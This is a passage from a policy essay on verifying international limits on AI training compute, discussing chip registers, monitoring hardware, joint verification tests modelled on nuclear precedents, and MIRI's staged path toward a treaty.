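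The IAEA also learned from a violation that was alarming but unfinished, and AI negotiators cannot count on a similar warning. In the two-period model, a completed breakout is the disaster itself if cheating is decisive, and otherwise shows only that strict inspection was unnecessary. Only an attempt that fails or is discovered early can warn the parties in time. In practice, a small violation might be harmless and a larger one decisive, but parties that plan to tighten after the first discovered violation are still betting that it will be small.

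The parties could shorten the delay by agreeing on a trigger in advance. For instance, wider inspections could begin automatically if anyone finds an undeclared cluster above a certain size. This promise is credible only if the inspectors have the means to carry it out.

### Buying the ability to tighten

Preparing for verification is much like buying a call option. Governments pay for the preparations whether or not they ever need strict inspection, and in return they can introduce it sooner. In the two-period model, the parties would use this option only 8 per cent of the time, when cheating is decisive and nobody has broken out yet. Each time they used it at H = 100, they would avoid an expected loss of 20 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 19. Multiplying that gain by the probability of 0.08 gives 1.52, the figure found above.

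A register of chips is the most basic preparation, since inspectors cannot monitor a cluster until they know where it is. Scher and colleagues propose deadlines for registering clusters after their agreement takes effect. Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls about when a cluster of that size could finish a training run at the agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Days needed for 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registration |
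|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

This timetable is feasible only if governments have done much of the work beforehand. Scher and colleagues want them to be already tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100s, and to have trained staff and prepared buildings for chips that must be moved. Sales records from chip makers would help show whether owners had declared all the chips they bought.

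Companies can also make their data centres easier to monitor. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group of 128 chips could go on serving users but could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere. If companies installed these limits before an agreement, inspectors would only have to check them.

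Other equipment takes longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years to design and test a secure monitoring processor and fit it to existing chips, and two to five years to build better security into new chips and replace most of the old ones. Chips that can run models but not train them would take at least two years to develop, if they are possible at all, and more time to mass-produce.

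Governments would not have to wait for all this. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the same research, inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart point out that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. But access also exposes secrets, so better equipment, by reducing the need for access, could make a strict standard easier to agree to as well as quicker to introduce.

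Some ways of keeping strict verification possible require governments to give up very little. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres inside sensitive military sites, where a rival's inspectors would be least welcome. Scher and colleagues also advise against building secret data centres.

### Testing before there is a treaty

Joint technical tests are another preparation, and the Group of Scientific Experts is the main precedent. Governments set up the group in Geneva in 1976, when a comprehensive test ban was still a long way off. Its seismologists worked out how stations in many countries could pool their data, and tested the system in several international trials. Diplomats began to negotiate the ban in January 1994 and opened it for signature in September 1996, according to the Nuclear Museum. They finished in less than three years partly because they could draw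 on two decades of technical work, and partly because the end of the Cold War had created political will that technical work could not.

The test ban also shows how much a verification system can do for governments without a treaty in force. Baker reports that the international sensor network, which had a verification budget of about $100 million in 2020, has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection under the treaty until it takes effect. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection.

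Daley considers the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model for AI, partly because it worked within arms control institutions that already existed. He proposes shorter rounds of testing in which chip makers, cloud companies, AI laboratories, government agencies and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what secrets it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. In one round, a team might hide a forbidden training run among a data centre's ordinary work while another team looked for it in the power and network records. A few months later, both teams could try again with better methods.

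Rivals can run such tests before they trust each other. The Joint Verification Experiments followed fourteen years of argument over the threshold treaty, and the treaty entered into force a little over two years after the experiments. This suggests that much of the delay was political, and that experiments can be quick once both governments want an answer.

### When preparations would be wasted

The ability to tighten has value only if governments would use it. At H = 100, if the parties would act on alarming evidence only one time in five, the ability would be worth 0.2 × 1.52, or about 0.3. If the burden of the preparations were 0.5, they would be worthwhile only if the chance of acting were at least about one in three. That chance depends partly on the agreement itself. As Baker notes, the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, while those that needed ratification in each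 country took years longer and still apply to fewer states. An AI agreement that let inspectors adopt new methods without fresh ratification would make the rest of the preparations more valuable.

Preparations also lose value if the chips have already scattered. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records may help trace some of them, but a register started today will miss others, and one started several years from now would miss more. The owner of hidden chips could also spread them out. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across twenty sites of 5,000 each. Even if splitting the work raised the cost by 30 per cent, a determined state could afford it, and each site would be much harder to spot than one huge data centre.

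Improvements in training are the hardest threat to plan for, because they may come in jumps instead of following the threefold yearly trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by using more computation when it answers a question, without a new training run. Inspectors who watched only for large training runs would miss these gains.

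The ability to tighten an agreement therefore declines over time, and governments have to keep renewing it. A lax agreement that restricted research as well as training might slow the decline, but rules on research are harder to verify than rules on chips. Without such restrictions, even governments that prepared well would have only a few years to tighten the agreement.

### MIRI's stages and its objection to small steps

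Scher and colleagues sketch a path from the present to their full agreement, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and China renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin to track chips and study verification. |
| 2 | They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on major AI systems and give notice of large training runs. |
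| 3 | They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used. |
| 4 | The full agreement takes effect. |
| 5 | Countries work on making superintelligence safe and on its social and political dangers. |
| 6 | They put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely. |

The strict standard applies only in the fourth stage, after three stages of building trust and capacity. Scher and colleagues give no dates for the stages. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles the channels of the second stage, but the two governments have not agreed to exchange yearly reports or announce training runs.

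The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not recommend starting with smaller steps that let AI research continue for now but keep a later halt possible. According to a footnote, governments might prefer such steps, but the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's researchers are nevertheless working on proposals for governments that choose the smaller steps.

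This objection is more about information than trust, because the ability to halt later is valuable only if governments will learn when to use it. In the two-period model, parties that start lax and learn nothing in the first period have no new reason to tighten, so their preparations may go unused. People who already think cheating would probably be decisive also have less to gain from waiting for evidence. If p were 0.5 instead of 0.1, starting strict would be better whenever H exceeded 11, rather than 51.

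But the footnote does not explain how to get a halt from governments unwilling to agree to one. Scher and colleagues defend their stages as a way to act until the political will exists. The history of the IAEA supports their case. Baker recounts that its first safeguards covered only research reactors, because many states resisted anything more. Governments then would have considered unannounced inspections an intolerable violation of their sovereignty. They accepted stronger measures after seeing that inspectors did not leak their secrets or disrupt their plants too badly.

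This evidence does not show how often a weak system grows into a strong one, because Baker starts with the strongest systems and finds weaker ones before them. The Biological Weapons Convention also began without inspections, and it still has none half a century later. A modest first agreement may build trust, or it may satisfy public demand for action and leave governments with no reason to go further.

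Small steps differ in how much they help if trust never develops. A joint declaration or a hotline does little for inspectors once relations break down, but a register of chips, a tested monitoring device or a legal duty to report large data centres would still help a government that suspected its rival of cheating. Governments that cannot yet agree on strict verification would do best to begin soon with steps like these, because each year of delay leaves more chips to find and smaller clusters to watch.
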